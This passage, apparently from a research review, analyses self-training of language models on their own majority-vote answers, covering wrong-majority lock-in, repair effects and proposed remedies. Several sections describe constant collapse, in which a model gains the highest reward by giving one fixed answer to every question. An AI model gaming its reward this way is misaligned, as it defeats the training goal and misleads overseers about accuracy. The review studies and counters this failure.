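That conclusion is too strong, because most of the correct rewards are zeros. Suppose ten answers are all wrong and only two match. Eight of the ten rewards are correctly zero, but the other two make a wrong answer more likely. Reward accuracy can therefore be high even if training makes wrong answers more likely on every question the model can't solve.

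### Collapse after the peak

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward for longer training on larger datasets. At its peak, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as before training. Early in training, it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers.

On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed as the reward from the model's own votes jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The same happened on an easier dataset after more than two passes through it.

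A model can earn the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question, a failure called constant collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and so always matches the majority. A model that always answers correctly earns the same reward, as does one that repeats the same wrong answer each time it sees a given question. Because the reward is the same for all three, training may settle on whichever is easiest to learn.

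Shafayat and colleagues argue that when problems are hard, learning to give the constant answer is easier than learning to solve them. When they trained only on the third of DAPO with the most one-sided votes, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data.

Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 didn't cause a collapse either. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and once all its answers agreed, there was nothing left to learn from. This prevents constant collapse on a small test set, but it also makes any wrong majority permanent.

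Two other remedies use information from outside the current model. A small validation set with correct answers can show when to stop training, since accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The original model can also supply all the labels before training begins. These fixed labels gave similar accuracy and more stable training because a collapsing model couldn't change them, but they also keep every wrong majority answer from the original model.

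### How a question settles on a wrong answer

Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that their share on MATH-500, AMC and AIME rises sharply with difficulty. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that the majority answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on about 25% of all MATH-500 problems and on 49% of those at the hardest level. In the AIME test by Zuo and colleagues, the majority was wrong on 63% of the problems at the start.

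Checking the reasoning may not expose a wrong majority answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* uses a language model to judge whether each solution's reasoning supports its final answer. This check could detect the collapse on DAPO, where random text preceded the answer, but it could miss a coherent argument based on a misconception.

When two answers are almost equally common, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, predicted the outcome before training began. Their model answered ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the winning letter did not change on any of them.

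Their basic law concerns the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers. If each answer has its own separate parameter, the chance that the runner-up wins is

P(Y > gap / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, η is the effective learning rate and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Making the learning rate four times smaller halves the noise, and the chance falls to 16%. A smaller learning rate thus makes the model more likely to keep its initial favourite, right or wrong.

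In a neural network, answers share parameters, so training on one also changes the scores of others. A matrix called the *kernel* describes these side effects. Suppose A and B are the leading answers and training on the votes lowers the score of C, which has little support. If A shares more parameters with C than B does, A's score also falls relative to B's, and B can overtake A. Hwang and colleagues measured the kernel before training and used it to simulate each contest. Their predictions had a smaller mean squared error than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A law that ignored the side effects fitted the results only if they multiplied the learning rate by 12 to 40.

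The law doesn't depend on which answer is correct. For 113 of the 500 questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B initially ranked a wrong answer first and the right one second, so swapping the two would correct the model. The test covers only single-letter answers, and results may differ for solutions with long reasoning.

### How many problems collapse together

Early lock-in explains wrong consensus on one question, but not why a model would give the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) addresses this, starting from He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with at most 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

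Ding's model has N yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of "yes" on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem, v is common to all of them and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v might be a preference for a particular number or answer format. If p is the probability of "yes" and three votes decide the label, the average push on one problem is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

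Training updates a problem's own parameter only when that problem comes up, 1/N of the time, but it updates v on every problem. If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their effects on v cancel. But suppose v drifts slightly towards "yes" by chance. While the probabilities are between 21% and 79%, this strengthens the push from problems that lean towards "yes" and weakens the push from the others, so the drift grows. Once the model is more certain than that about each problem, the drift shrinks.

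The outcome depends on whether the model becomes certain about the individual problems before the drift takes over. With more problems, certainty takes longer. The critical number is about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial drift, a is the starting confidence and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F. If λ = 0.1 and the model starts out 62% sure of each answer, F(a) is 0.058. Simulations put the numerator at about 2.6, so collapse should begin at about 510 problems. In simulations with these settings it began at 536. Above the critical number, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. If the model started out more than 79% sure of every answer, it never collapsed.

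Ding then trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits summed to more than the last three. A design in which common shifts cancelled out never collapsed, but adding a common bias brought collapse back. This is good evidence that collapse needs a shared direction. The theory was worse at predicting which networks would collapse. It predicted no risk for one network based on its initial state, yet 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed. The coupling between problems can change during training, but it changed little in that type of network. Ding didn't test pretrained language models.

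### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues instead ask why training on votes follows training on correct answers so closely at first. For each of five language models, they compared the updates that the two kinds of reward would produce from the same answers.

In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels matter mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction. Errors in unrelated directions grow with the square root of the batch size, while a shared signal grows in proportion to the batch size itself, so going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies the errors by 4 and the signal by 16.

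They tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on answer length. If a share ε of the rewards is reversed at random, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. This is the factor 1 − e+ − e− from peer loss, with both noise rates equal to ε. The table gives the estimated cosine between the average update and the correct one. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

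| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by answer length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With majority votes, 7.5% of the rewards were wrong and the cosine was 0.997, so the errors behaved like random ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems where its original majority was wrong, although it hadn't trained on them. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

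The comparison leaves out questions on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, because correct rewards then give GRPO nothing to learn from. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch. When every answer is wrong, majority voting can still reward the most common one, so the comparison misses some of the cases where voting does the most harm.

Similar updates also led to different final models. On MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers.

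### How repair and collapse fit together

In all of these accounts, what a model learns on one question depends on the others it trains on. Wilson and colleagues found that this can correct wrong majorities, while Ding shows that it can push the model towards giving the same answer to every question. Hwang and colleagues' results fall in between. When they trained on 64 questions together, the initially favoured answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately. Sharing parameters also changed how often each answer letter won, which doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

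Part of the apparent conflict comes from how often a model sees each question. Wilson and colleagues measured repair on problems outside the training set, while Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same questions until one answer won. A wrong majority may therefore be easy to correct on a new question but almost impossible on one the model has trained on repeatedly.

Wilson and colleagues' runs may also have ended before collapse would have started. They lasted twenty steps with 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy on DAPO peaked. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ.

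They did find a possible early sign. The errors from different training steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards. Ding's theory requires only a small common bias that grows over time. Tracking these errors until a model collapses would show whether they are that bias.

The practical advice differs more sharply. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions so that errors cancel. Ding's model implies that a large set of uncertain problems is dangerous, and Ding suggests starting with questions the model is already confident about or training in small chunks. Shafayat and colleagues found fixed labels about as good as updated ones, whereas Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels provided much less of the correct update. Both findings could be true if the model learns less per step from fixed labels but can use them for longer.

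### What a peer term would change

Majority voting rewards agreement among answers to the same question but does not penalize agreement between answers to different questions. A peer term would deduct ξ whenever an answer matches the model's answer to another, randomly chosen question. The table shows the effect for AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, assuming that the correct answers are evenly spread and ξ = 1.

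| Model's behaviour | Match with own majority | Match on different questions | Reward with peer term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 100% |
| One fixed wrong answer per question, evenly spread | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0% |
| Always answers "0" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The peer term removes the reward for collapsing to a constant answer but hardly reduces the reward for a wrong consensus. Answers to different open-ended questions rarely match, so the term subtracts almost nothing. It would subtract even less for essays or long explanations, unless the method compared their general content.

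For yes-or-no problems, Ding tested a term much like the peer term, which adds β times the entropy of all the answers in a batch. This entropy is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the share of "yes" answers is x away from one half, the entropy is about ln 2 − 2x², and the match rate on different questions is ½ + 2x². Both terms therefore penalise small imbalances in the same way.

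Ding shows that any β above ½ stops the common drift in the simplified model. In a policy gradient, the peer term treats the other question's answer as fixed, so it opposes the drift half as strongly for the same weight. By the same calculation, the peer term would need a weight of at most 1, which is the standard weight in correlated agreement.

In Ding's simulations, the entropy bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had settled on a pattern in the digits that was unrelated to the task. A peer term would not prevent this either. A language model that always answered with the first number in the question would agree with itself completely and still give different answers to different questions.

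The peer term also has to act before a model's answers to a question all become the same. After that, every answer receives the same deduction, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group mean. The term can therefore help prevent a collapse but can't reverse a complete one.

As in peer loss, the term also has a cost when correct answers are unequally common, because it favours the rarer ones.

### Votes from a second learner

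Votes from another model can correct some of the errors that a peer term does not. Suppose again that a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The label is now the majority vote of nine answers from an equally accurate partner. If both models make the same mistake, the average push towards the right answer is −0.11. If they make different mistakes, the push is +0.06, because the model's right answer earns a reward 27% of the time and its wrong answer never does.

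A partner that is usually wrong can therefore still help if its mistakes differ from the model's. The analysis of Co-RL required the partner to be right more than half the time because it allowed only one wrong answer, but that requirement isn't always necessary when several wrong answers are possible. The benefit can disappear once the model starts giving its partner's wrong answer too, since the partner's votes reward that answer more often than the right one.

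*Co-rewarding* takes its second opinion from either another view of the training data or the lagging copy described earlier, and reports that both approaches reduce collapse and make training more stable. But a model that always answers "0" also agrees with itself across two views of a question, and its lagging copy eventually learns to answer "0" too. Two separate models could also receive full rewards by always answering "0", though they would first have to converge on that answer.

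Constant collapse therefore remains one of the best-scoring outcomes even with a second learner. The evidence supports the claim that a second learner delays collapse, perhaps for a long time if the models differ, as the mixed-family pairs in Co-RL did for most of their training. It doesn't show that a second learner prevents collapse indefinitely.

### Better votes and outside evidence

Several methods keep a single model but use its answers more carefully. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when it meets strict conditions, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards all information about minority answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)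 studies when votes are reliable in training with DPO. These methods can reduce the harm from close votes, but when a model holds a confident misconception, the wrong answer wins by a clear majority.

Zhang and colleagues reward a solution based on how it reaches its answer. At each step, they check which of the candidate answers the model finds most likely. The reward is higher if the model favours the solution's final answer at most steps and settles on it early, as tends to happen in correct solutions. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, their method reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO trained on correct answers.

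If every solution has the same answer, however, there are no other candidates, so the formula gives this part of the reward its highest value. Zhang and colleagues focus on questions that produce several answers and add a bonus for unexpected steps to keep the solutions varied. A misconception that leads straight to one wrong answer could still earn a high reward.

Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the model's answers. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the solution's final answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. For example, if five solutions give a wrong answer and four give the right one, the wrong answer normally wins. If three of the right solutions pass, none of the wrong ones do, and each passing solution counts as three votes, the right answer wins by ten to five.

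Compared with ordinary majority-vote training, the check raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is about one and a half of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on the easiest level and by 2.0 on the hardest, where wrong majorities are more common. The program follows the solution's reasoning, so it can catch an arithmetic mistake but may repeat a mistake in how the solution set up the problem.
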